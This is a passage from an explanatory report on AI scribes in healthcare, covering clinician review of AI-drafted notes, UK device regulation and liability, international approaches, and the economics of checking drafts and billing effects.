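But doctors do much of their reasoning during the consultation, before there is any note. Editing can also involve reasoning, as when the neurologist in California changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Before AI, doctors often copied text from earlier notes, so not every note reflected careful thought. Reports of clinicians not recognising their notes or remembering their patients are evidence about memory, and only indirectly about reasoning. A stronger test would compare how well clinicians with and without a scribe diagnose patients, and what they remember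 at the next visit.

Doctors could instead use AI for reading and do the writing themselves. Verma and colleagues argue for using their summaries of past records this way, with doctors consulting the summaries but still documenting the visit in their own words. This might protect doctors' reasoning, but it would lose most of the time savings that make scribes attractive.

### Trainees who have never worked without drafts

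Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire skills that experienced doctors can lose. The Edinburgh review warns that AI scribes could deprive clinicians of opportunities to learn clinical reasoning. The colonoscopy study can't show whether this happens, because all its doctors were experienced.

Trainees might find omissions especially hard to catch, because doctors have traditionally learned what a complete note contains partly by writing notes. A trainee who has only edited drafts might treat the AI scribe's usual format as the standard and miss anything it regularly leaves out. But she might also learn what belongs in a note by reading good drafts, as trainees do with their seniors' notes.

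AI could also hide gaps in a trainee's ability. In a study by Yu and colleagues, consultants in blood diseases initially scored significantly higher than doctors who had recently finished their residency. After both groups saw the AI's suggestions, the difference was no longer significant, though with only seven doctors in each group, a real difference may have remained. Still, a supervisor who saw only the final answers would have learned little about what the junior doctors could do alone.

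Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI. For notes, a supervisor could ask a trainee to write some herself before opening the AI scribe's draft, then compare both versions with a recording of the consultation. The trainee would get practice at writing notes and see what she had left out, and the supervisor would learn whether she could spot the scribe's omissions.

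## Who is responsible when a wrong note is signed?

In England, a clinician who signs an AI-written note takes professional responsibility for it. If she carelessly misses an error and it harms a patient, her employer will usually have to pay compensation. The patient would find it harder to claim from the company that made the AI scribe. No court seems to have ruled on a signed AI note yet, so this is how lawyers expect existing law to apply.

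### When does a scribe count as a medical device?

The MHRA decides whether a scribe has a medical purpose from the maker's claims in its instructions, labelling and advertising, so a scribe isn't a medical device just because it uses a large language model. The agency's guidance of 29 July 2026 gives nine examples.

In these examples, a scribe that only summarises a consultation for the clinician to review is an administrative tool, because its maker doesn't intend it to add anything beyond what the doctor and patient discussed. The same software is a medical device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis.

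A scribe that files its own notes and orders tests is also a medical device, because it makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make or oversee. Scribes may well develop in this direction. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to NHS leaders, predicts that scribes will help with ordering medicines and tests.

Small differences in function can also affect whether software counts as a medical device. In the MHRA's examples, software that suggests a clinical code for a condition the doctor named is not a device, provided it doesn't deduce diagnoses from anything left implicit. A scribe that suggested a code for uncontrolled blood pressure because the man with the cough said he had stopped his tablets would no longer fit the example. Software that reminds the clinician about possibly missing data can stay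 outside device law, which should help anyone building a checker for omissions.

A scribe sometimes produces output its maker didn't intend. When it invents an examination, it adds something nobody discussed, which the administrative scribe in the MHRA's example is not supposed to do. The MHRA holds that unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose. It expects makers to prevent such errors through design and to rely on warnings only as a last resort. But if the product isn't a device, the MHRA can't use device law to enforce that.

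If a product counts as a medical device, its maker must monitor how it performs after it is sold and report serious incidents to the MHRA. How much outside scrutiny the product gets depends on its class. Makers of products in Class I, the lowest, declare their own compliance, but an independent body must certify products in Class IIa and above. A scribe would be in Class IIa if it estimated the probability of a disease for doctors to rely on when choosing treatment.

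Until July 2026, NHS England wanted even scribes that only summarised to have at least Class I medical device status. It announced this position in June 2025, and SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, then set it out for practices. Under NHS England's earlier guidance for buyers, summarising with generative AI was probably enough to make a product a device. The revised guidance refers buyers to the MHRA's test.

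### What must a hospital or practice do?

NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to do most of the work to make it safe. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a hazard log, and assess the risks to patients' data. It must also confirm that the supplier has completed its own safety assessment. These requirements also apply to pilots, which can last at most four months.

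Once the scribe is in use, NHS England wants organisations to audit notes and collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. In the July letter, it also asks boards to secure contracts that let them check a supplier's compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. Somebody has to review each new feature, because it could turn an administrative scribe into a medical device. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may look at whether staff have had suitable training and know how to report problems.

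The letter asks boards to consider automation bias and to make sure users review, validate and approve the scribe's output. It doesn't ask them to set aside time for review or to measure how many errors clinicians miss. A board could therefore satisfy itself on every point in the letter without knowing whether review works in its own clinics.

### Has the risk moved to clinicians?

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, argues that AI scribes do more than record, because they select what is important in a conversation, and this selection can influence a diagnosis. If a summary leaves out something relevant and a patient comes to harm, the college expects clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility than they would if scribes were regulated as medical devices. It also objects that two similar products could face different rules because their makers market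 them differently.

The college's account of summarising fits the evidence on errors. Only one of the products in Fox and colleagues' audit left out diagnoses, and a buyer couldn't have learned that from the maker's stated purpose for it.

techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) gives the industry's side. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argues that regulation should be proportionate to risk, and that it makes no sense to impose the same requirements on an AI scribe and an algorithm that reads scans. It describes the old Class I requirement as a cautious interim position. Trusts that disagree can still insist on device status when they buy.

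The MHRA argues partly that the law leaves it little choice, since software without a medical purpose doesn't meet the definition of a device. According to *AVT* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the July guidance clarifies existing law and doesn't change the MHRA's approach. But the college is right that something changed, because NHS suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the national registry.

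The college's concern seems more justified about safety monitoring than about who pays for errors. Clinicians were already responsible for their records, and Class I registration didn't make a manufacturer pay for errors that a clinician missed. But it did require the manufacturer to look for serious incidents and report them. If three hospitals each find that an AI scribe adds made-up allergies to notes, they can report it through the NHS incident system, but device law no longer requires the manufacturer to investigate or tell the regulator.

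Suppliers may monitor their products anyway. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, an executive at Accurx, which sells a scribe, says the company reviews a random sample of notes every month. NHS England also asks suppliers, through its registry, how they monitor performance. Neither the reviews nor the registry gives hospitals the error rates they would need to compare products, and Accurx could presumably stop its reviews.

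### What happens if a missed error harms a patient?

Suppose the GP in the invented case signs the draft without noticing that it doesn't mention that the man is no longer taking his blood pressure tablets. A month later, a colleague reads the note, assumes he is still taking them and doesn't ask. The man then has a stroke and wants compensation.

He could claim that the GP was negligent. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), another law firm's commentary, explains how such a claim would probably work. It draws on a statement by a group of legal experts who advise on how the law applies to new technology. The statement doesn't bind the courts, but it relies on familiar principles.

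A court would apply the Bolam test, the usual test for medical negligence. The GP was not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did, so long as that opinion withstands logical analysis. Expert witnesses would explain what a reasonable GP should have done with the draft, and official guidance would be part of the evidence. If she signed the note without reading it, she would struggle to defend herself, because NHS England explicitly tells her to review it.

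The outcome is less clear if she read the draft carefully and still missed the gap. Most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed each planted flaw. A defendant could use such results to argue that competent doctors often miss errors in AI drafts. But the court considers what responsible doctors would accept, not how often they make mistakes. The patient's lawyers could use the same experiment to argue that doctors shouldn't rely on a quick read.

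Training could matter too. Clyde & Co notes that a professional who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough may struggle to show that she used it with reasonable care. In Blease and colleagues' 2025 survey, few of the GPs who used generative AI for clinical tasks had received any professional training in it.

The man would also have to prove that the omission probably caused his stroke, by showing that the colleague would have acted on a correct note and that restarting treatment would have prevented the harm. Even the omission could be hard to prove. If the practice deleted the recording after sign-off, as NHS England allows, the signed note may be the only evidence of whether he mentioned the tablets. Clyde & Co advises defendants to preserve audit trails and evidence of human oversight, which is a reason to be cautious about deleting recordings.

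If the GP is an employee and was negligent, her employer is liable. NHS trusts also owe patients a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain responsible for treatment even when they rely on someone else's product to provide it. Clyde & Co therefore thinks a trust is unlikely to escape a claim by arguing that the AI was defective. NHS England says GP practices have the same duty.

The trust or practice may be able to recover some of the money from the supplier, either under their contract or through a 1978 law on sharing liability. This is why both NHS England and Clyde & Co emphasise contracts so heavily. A good contract helps the trust or practice protect its budget, but makes little difference to whether the patient can prove his claim.

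The patient's position is weakest if the clinician acted reasonably and the AI was wrong, because his negligence claim against her would fail. He might instead sue under product liability law, which concerns defects in the product rather than the clinician's conduct. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not cover software that isn't part of a physical product. Clyde & Co thinks that it may cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but not a chatbot. Most scribes would presumably be treated like the chatbot. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, plans to review the definition of a product, and Clyde & Co expected a consultation by the end of 2026.

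A clinician could also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who refuses a system that is good at finding tumours. The risk seems remote for a doctor who prefers to write her own notes, because nobody has shown that AI scribes make records safer.

Compensation is separate from professional discipline. NHS England tells staff they are professionally responsible for any information a scribe collects on their behalf. An employer that pays a claim can't take over that responsibility, so the GP's regulator could still investigate her. Doctors who use tools their employer hasn't approved take a further risk. In June 2025, NHS England's position was that liability for a scribe that didn't meet its standards lay with the organisation or the individual clinician.

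Until a court rules, nobody can be sure how it would weigh any of this. NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted" and advises organisations to involve their lawyers before buying it. The first cases may be slow to arrive, since an error can stay in a record for years before it harms anyone.

### Are clinicians becoming a liability sink?

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its remit included how to distribute legal liability, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). The Commission's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners agreed unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

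The best-known recommendation in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) is staged authorisation for new AI models, which the Commission compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A hospital would use a new model under close supervision until it was shown to work well. The blueprint also lists continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to information about their safety and stronger enforcement powers.

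These measures are mainly for medical devices, so they would do little about an ordinary scribe. That could change, because the Commission also wants to update the definition of a device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's concern that many AI products are in Class I because their makers declared them so, which leaves regulators and hospitals with a limited understanding of their risks. This suggests that the NHS's old Class I requirement was a fairly weak safeguard, though having no requirement isn't necessarily better.

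The recommendations on shared responsibility seem more relevant to scribes. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out what each will do to control risks, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also asks the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

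The Commission warned that clinicians could become **liability sinks**, people who are blamed for a system's failures that they have no means to prevent. Healthcare Management reported that Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, welcomed this warning. She also agreed with the Commission that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage.

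The term fits some scribe errors better than others. The GP could have removed the invented "no leg swelling" by reading the draft, and it seems fair to expect that of her. But she doesn't choose the product, decide how many patients she sees in a morning or control when the supplier updates the model. In an NHS trust, she is unlikely to pay the compensation herself, so she mainly risks her reputation and perhaps her licence. A clinician who fears this may check more carefully or avoid the tool.

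Townley was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law. She argued that clearer rules would stop doctors taking the blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products. Although Medical Protection has an interest in moving liability from doctors to developers, her criticism has some merit. Better contracts would split the cost between hospitals and suppliers, but they would still leave a patient harmed by faulty software without a clear claim against the company that made it.

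In the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (6 October 2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out its first steps on each, but accepting them doesn't by itself change who is liable. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes work when AI is involved.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, announced an investigation into hospital scribes on 6 August 2026. It expects to publish its findings in the summer of 2027, which should provide better evidence on accountability. Mills & Reeve reports that the investigation will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for their safety, both locally and nationally.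 HSSIB's investigations look for lessons and don't assign blame, so they won't settle who is legally liable. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive describes scribes as an example of technology that is spreading before anyone fully understands its effects on safety.

### Do the rules explain how to review a note?

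Officials agree that clinicians must review AI notes, but they give little detail about how. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Only 13 were directly about AI scribes or AI-written notes, while the others covered related subjects, such as privacy or medical devices. The clearest point of agreement among the 13 was that a clinician must check the draft. The table gives some of their instructions.

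| Issuer | Instruction or finding | What it offers the person checking |
|---|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician must confirm that the notes are true, accurate and complete | A standard to meet |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Scribes can invent diagnoses, omit or add treatment steps, and confuse similar words | Errors to look for |
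| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Software should flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone verifies it | A sign of whether review has happened |
| Shared Health Manitoba | Notes should carry a label naming the scribe that generated them | A sign of where the text came from |
| South West Healthcare Centre of Digital Excellence, England | Every product tested made errors, and accuracy changed over time | A reason to stay alert after updates |

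Few of the 13 documents specify how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect that time. Atiku also points out that a duty to make sure a note is "true, accurate, and complete" leaves unclear whether a clinician should compare the note with her memory, the transcript, the audio or what the patient says. These comparisons would take very different amounts of work.

It is also hard to prove that a doctor read a note before signing it. Ontario's flags would show that someone had marked the note as reviewed, but a doctor can do that without reading it. An edit log is no better, for the reasons the London summary illustrates. If a patient sued, neither side might be able to prove whether the GP had read the draft carefully.

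Atiku calls the convention that AI text remains provisional until a clinician approves it a "drafting fiction". He doesn't mean that anyone is being dishonest. Hospitals used provisional drafts long before AI, when secretaries typed doctors' dictation. He worries that the convention treats the clinician's approval as a safeguard without ensuring that she can do the checking it depends on. He recommends defining a reasonable standard of review, protecting time for it, and monitoring how well AI scribes work for people with different accents and languages.

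The documents are also vague about what should happen after someone finds an error. They rarely specify when an omission or invented statement becomes a reportable incident. None of the documents Atiku cites on equity states how unequal a scribe's performance must be before a hospital should stop using it.

The analysis has some weaknesses. Atiku coded the documents alone, and he removed 344 of 714 codes when he checked his first pass against the sources. The check was admirably careful, but it also shows how much the results depend on one person's judgement. He excluded advice from professional membership bodies such as the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association because they don't regulate doctors, but that advice might well include practical instructions on checking. His search ended on 10 May 2026, before the MHRA's guidance and NHS England's July letter,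 though the letter doesn't give a method of review either.

### How do other countries divide the responsibility?

Australia places responsibility for the note on the clinician, much as England does. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care states that clinicians remain responsible for the quality and accuracy of a scribe's summaries. According to Atiku, the Australasian Institute of Digital Health says that the scribe itself is not responsible for the notes.

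Ontario focuses more on the organisation and the design of its software. Even if a public body has vetted a supplier, each organisation that holds health records must make its own checks. The requirement to block unreviewed notes is more practical than reminding clinicians again, because it stops a note from spreading before anyone has approved it.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Similarly, the MHRA, in one of its examples, classes software that suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning as a device. Both approaches assume that a clinician who can see the reasons is better protected, but the experiments on AI explanations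 give little support for that.

American patients face some of the same problems in court as English ones. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, found few rulings on physical injuries caused by AI or other software and analysed 51 such cases. The cases involved defective software for managing care, doctors' use of software in their decisions, and faulty software in medical devices. The institute concluded that traditional product liability law makes it hard to hold software developers liable. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School also expects patients to struggle to prove that an AI product was at fault, partly because they have limited access to information about how it works.

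The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the conditions for review. Makers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device. A scribe that only summarises would therefore probably not be covered, but one that recommends treatment might be. The rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

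## What does checking cost, and who gains from the time saved?

Reading and correcting an AI draft takes between about half and all of the time needed to write the note, according to the few studies that have measured or estimated both. American clinicians use a little of the time they save for extra visits. Their employers may gain more from higher billing codes, which insurers are now resisting. In the NHS, which pays for care mainly from fixed budgets, clinicians are more likely to gain a less hurried day.

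### The net saving on one note

The net saving on a note is the time it would take to write without AI, minus the time the clinician spends reviewing and correcting the draft. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* timed physicians in simulated primary care visits. Without a scribe, they typed for an average of 329 seconds per visit. With one, they typed and wrote for 100 seconds, but they also spent 29 seconds generating the note and 30 seconds more on scrolling, presumably to read the draft. The net saving was about 2 minutes 50 seconds, or less if they also read without scrolling.

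The visits as a whole were only about a minute shorter with the scribe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without it, the physicians had done more than half of their typing during the visit, so they would have spent much of the saved time with the patient anyway. With the scribe, they needed 209 seconds to finish after the conversation ended, compared with 155 without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. A scribe may therefore free the doctor to look at the patient but leave more work for afterwards.

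Savings elsewhere were smaller. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, an orthopaedic practice took 81 seconds to document a visit, or 55 seconds to edit an AI draft instead. Eye doctors in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* corrected an AI summary in 54 seconds, compared with an estimated 110 seconds to write one themselves, but the AI's summaries were also shorter. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which editing a draft took 4.5 minutes, as long as the UCLA doctors spent on an average note before they had a scribe.

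AI did not save some emergency doctors any editing time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with AI and some without spent a median of 19.2 minutes actively editing the AI notes and 18.4 minutes on the others. However, they finished the AI notes hours earlier, which helps whoever treats the patient next.

Estimates of time saved can be badly wrong if they leave out correction. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* puts the time to type all the final notes at 17.4 hours. Subtracting the 3.1 hours for reading the drafts suggests a saving of over 14 hours, but the doctors also added 18,140 words. Typing those at the same speed would take another 5.8 hours, reducing the saving to about two minutes a note.

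*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms in general, argues that the business case for an AI tool depends on the cost of checking its output relative to the cost of doing the work. Even with full review, a tool pays for itself if checking is much cheaper, but not if it costs nearly as much. The second case is roughly that of a doctor who has to work through a diagnosis herself to judge the AI's suggestion.

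### How long is it worth checking?

A simple model shows how a clinician might decide when to stop checking. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each minute of checking costs the clinician *c*, a draft contains a serious error with probability *p*, and a missed error costs her *L*. If she checks for *t* minutes, she misses an error that is there with probability exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how easy errors are to find. With *k* = 1, the chance of missing it is 37% after one minute, 14% after two and 5% after three. Her total expected cost is

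*ct* + *pL* exp(−*kt*)

The clinician should stop checking when another moment of her time is worth as much as the harm from missed errors it would prevent, which happens at *t* = ln(*pkL*/*c*)/*k*. The share of signed notes that still contain a serious error is then *p* exp(−*kt*) = *c*/(*kL*), which does not depend on *p*, the error rate of the drafts.

The table uses *c* = £2, *k* = 1 and *L* = £1,000.

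| Drafts with a serious error | Minutes of checking | Share of errors missed | Signed notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.0 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

A better scribe therefore saves the clinician time without making her notes safer, until errors become so rare that she stops checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a theory of search from the 1940s to derive the same result for anyone who checks AI drafts. His version also includes the time spent repairing errors.

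The clinician in the third row misses a fifth of errors and the one in the second row misses 4%, yet their signed notes are equally safe. So a high miss rate in a planted-error experiment doesn't necessarily mean that people are checking badly for the error rate they face. But the invented numbers greatly understate how many errors clinicians miss. With errors in 22% of drafts, as in the experiment on patient messages, the model predicts that doctors would miss about 1% of errors, but the real doctors missed about two thirds. Errors may be harder to find than they are in the model, or the doctors may have trusted the drafts too much. Missing an error in an experiment also has almost no consequences for a doctor.

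A clinic would need to check many drafts to establish that checking is no longer worthwhile. By Lijo's method, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of drafts contain a serious error, it would need to audit about 1,500 drafts and find no serious errors. It might have to repeat the audit after an update to the scribe.

Employers can influence the other quantities. If links to the transcript made errors twice as easy to find, the clinician in the second row would check for 2.0 minutes instead of 3.2 and sign half as many notes with errors. If instead a busier schedule made each minute of her time twice as valuable, she would sign twice as many notes with errors.

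*L* is also the cost to the clinician, which may be much lower than the harm to the patient, especially as her employer usually pays any compensation. If the harm to the patient is valued at £10,000, she should check for 5.5 minutes, but her own lower cost gives her reason to stop after 3.2 minutes.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the clinician will find any error if she looks for long enough. But she may never find a misheard drug name if she has only the transcript, or an omission if she has forgotten what was left out. Suppose she can't find a fifth of serious errors however long she looks. She would then sign 1.2% of notes with a serious error if 5% of drafts had one, and 0.4% if 1% did, so better drafts would make the record safer after all. This may be the most important exception for AI scribes, because so many of their errors are omissions.

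The model also assumes that the clinician knows how often the scribe is wrong. If she thinks 0.5% of drafts have serious errors when 5% do, she checks for less than a minute and signs ten times as many notes with errors. She saves £4.60 worth of time, but the extra errors cost her an average of £18 per note. If she instead thinks the scribe is ten times worse than it is, she loses only £2.80 overall, so when she is unsure, it is cheaper to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

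Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI reviewer checking AI-written business briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The model predicts that checking declines gradually as the stated error rate falls, but the AI reviewer checked either nearly all the figures or almost none. Human reviewers may not follow either pattern.

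Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a model in which workers can spend the time they save on more projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI increases their total output. If they overrate it, they cut their own effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the combined results worse. If they underrate it, results still improve, but more slowly.

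Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and argues that checking very accurate output can therefore take more effort. If errors became twice as hard to find when their rate fell from 5% to 1%, the more accurate scribe would leave errors in 0.4% of signed notes, twice as many as the less accurate one.

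### Can employers pay for vigilance?

An employer could reward clinicians for accurate notes, but this gets more expensive as AI improves. In the model, if errors fall from 5% to 1% of drafts, the cost the clinician bears for a missed error must rise from £1,000 to £5,000 to keep her checking for 3.2 minutes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may rationally delay adoption, leave the AI unsupervised, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

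Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment scheme based on accuracy alone avoids the problem. They suggest planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying people for catching them. If real errors occurred in 1% of drafts and the hospital planted errors in another 4%, the clinician would have reason to check as if 5% were wrong, and only 0.04% of her signed notes would contain a real error.

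Planting errors works only if clinicians can't tell the planted errors from real ones and care equally about both. The method was designed for tasks such as data labelling, where a planted error does no harm. A hospital would need software that reliably removed every planted error before the note reached the patient's record.

### Do people behave as the models assume?

People seem to check less when an AI expresses confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI expressed certainty that it was true than when the AI expressed complete uncertainty. This had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgement.

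Radiologists fit the simple model less well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, and it slowed them down by about 4%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

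The radiologists could replace a good judgement with a worse one, whereas in the simple model a longer check can only remove errors. On average, they gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

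That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to consultation notes. Radiologists were more accurate when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. A doctor who was in the room knows much more that the scribe doesn't, so letting the scribe file its own notes would lose more information. The study also used an image classifier from 2019 and measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experts, not against what was actually wrong with the patient.

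### Extra visits and the price of a scribe

Commercial scribes cost from $99 to more than $600 per physician per month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*. The five-system American study found that clinicians with a scribe had one extra visit every two weeks. Mass General Brigham says this brought in $167 a month per clinician, which would cover a $99 scribe but not a $600 one.

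Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found somewhat larger gains at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters had 0.8 more visits a week and billed for more work, which the researchers value at $3,044 a year, or about $254 a month. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Because UCSF researchers co-led the larger study, the two studies may include some of the same physicians.

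Both figures are revenue, before subtracting the cost of the extra visits. Buyers may also overestimate how much time a scribe saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the saving of five minutes per encounter that Microsoft publicised with the savings of 46 and 57 seconds measured in two studies, one of Microsoft's scribe and one of a competitor's.

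Clinicians don't spend most of the saved time on extra visits. At the rate in the five-system study, a clinician with 20 hours of appointments a week would save about 40 minutes on documentation. If visits last 30 minutes, an extra half-visit would use 15 of those minutes, not counting its documentation. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' written comments about scribes, one clinician complained that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

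UCSF didn't require its physicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, so its results show what they chose to do. Another employer could require more visits. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more appointment capacity among the benefits of AI tools, but there is little evidence on how many employers have raised their patient targets.

A higher appointment target could easily take up more time than the scribe saves. If a doctor saves 16 minutes a day and her employer adds a 20-minute appointment, she finishes later than before and has one more note to check. She also has less time for each check, so in the model she misses more errors. The employer gets the income from the extra visit, while she and her patients bear much of the risk.

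### Higher billing codes

Under fee-for-service, an American insurer pays for each visit or procedure, and pays more for a visit if the note shows it was complex. A scribe that records more detail can therefore raise income without extra patients. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, which rises with the diagnoses in the member's record. More complete notes then mainly benefit the insurer, unless its contract shares the gain with the doctors.

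Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) collect some early figures in *Policy brief*. In a Texas cancer practice, the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. At Riverside Health in Virginia, billed physician work rose by 11%, though that figure comes from the AI scribe's supplier.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* finds a similar pattern across hospitals. The shift towards the most expensive codes for new patients was typically 12 to 20 percentage points, according to *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* from ACDIS, an association for clinical documentation specialists.

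Higher codes don't prove overcharging. Trilliant's research chief told TechTarget, in *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, that doctors had probably been billing too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared accusations of fraud. The AHA calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to other causes, such as an ageing population. But an analysis by Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers linked $663 million of inpatient spending to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding, according to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*.

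Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake, so neither is neutral. Axios reports that representatives of both sides in one working group agreed that billing had become more intensive, but good data for 2025 were still lacking. Showing how much of the increase is justified would require keeping some recordings of visits and comparing them with the bills.

Billing also affects what clinicians do with their review time. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues said that discussing options the patient doesn't take still counts as time spent, and "it justifies billing". A doctor with one minute left could add that discussion to the note or look for a missing allergy, but only adding the discussion would bring in money.

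Insurers have started to resist this trend. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically paying for many of the more complex visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher level. According to HealthLeaders, the chief executive of Elevance, another large insurer, said the company was "very aggressively addressing" the trend.

If insurers cut their rates for everyone, clinics that adopted scribes early will have benefited for a few years, while those that adopt late may get only the lower rates. Dai and colleagues worry most about small practices and clinics for poor patients, which can least afford the software and the staff to adjust it. Patients may also pay more. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* describes a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that names AI documentation and coding among the main contributors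 to rising costs in 2027, which could increase insurance premiums.

### When the budget is fixed

An NHS hospital or practice has much less to gain from a more detailed note. Some English primary care payments depend on recorded diagnoses or activity, but Dai and colleagues think scribes may be less able to change revenue there. The subscription is still a cash cost that must come out of someone's budget.

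Shand and Morris, who are evaluating scribes for the NHS, warn in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (2026) that saved time doesn't automatically turn into money or appointments. A GP who saves two minutes in each of five consultations has saved ten minutes, but she can't fit in another patient because those minutes aren't consecutive. Unless someone redesigns the schedule, she gets what they call "breathing space".

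That may be worth paying for, because a less exhausted doctor might stay in the job longer and replacing one is expensive. But few studies have measured staff retention or costs, so an NHS organisation that buys a scribe to save money is mostly guessing. Under a fixed budget, doctors at least have less reason to spend their review time on billing details.

### Human scribes, secretaries and coders

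Employers could also gain by employing fewer people to handle records. Human scribes' jobs are the most obviously at risk, because the software does much of the same work. Judging by the emergency department that compared the two, a doctor whose human scribe was replaced with AI would spend about 50 more minutes over 20 adult patients. The hospital would save the scribe's wages, but the doctor would do part of the scribe's job. Having human scribes review AI drafts may suit some employers better. O'Kane and colleagues describe one service where this increased billed work by 12.1%.

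Medical secretaries and billing coders face a less direct threat. AI scribes can already draft referral letters and suggest procedure codes, but a person still has to check and send the letters. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, from the US Congress's audit agency (GAO), repeats one developer's claim that its coding software saved a health system's emergency departments more than $1 million a year. The claim doesn't show how many coders lost their jobs or moved to other work, and there is little public evidence on either for secretaries or human scribes.

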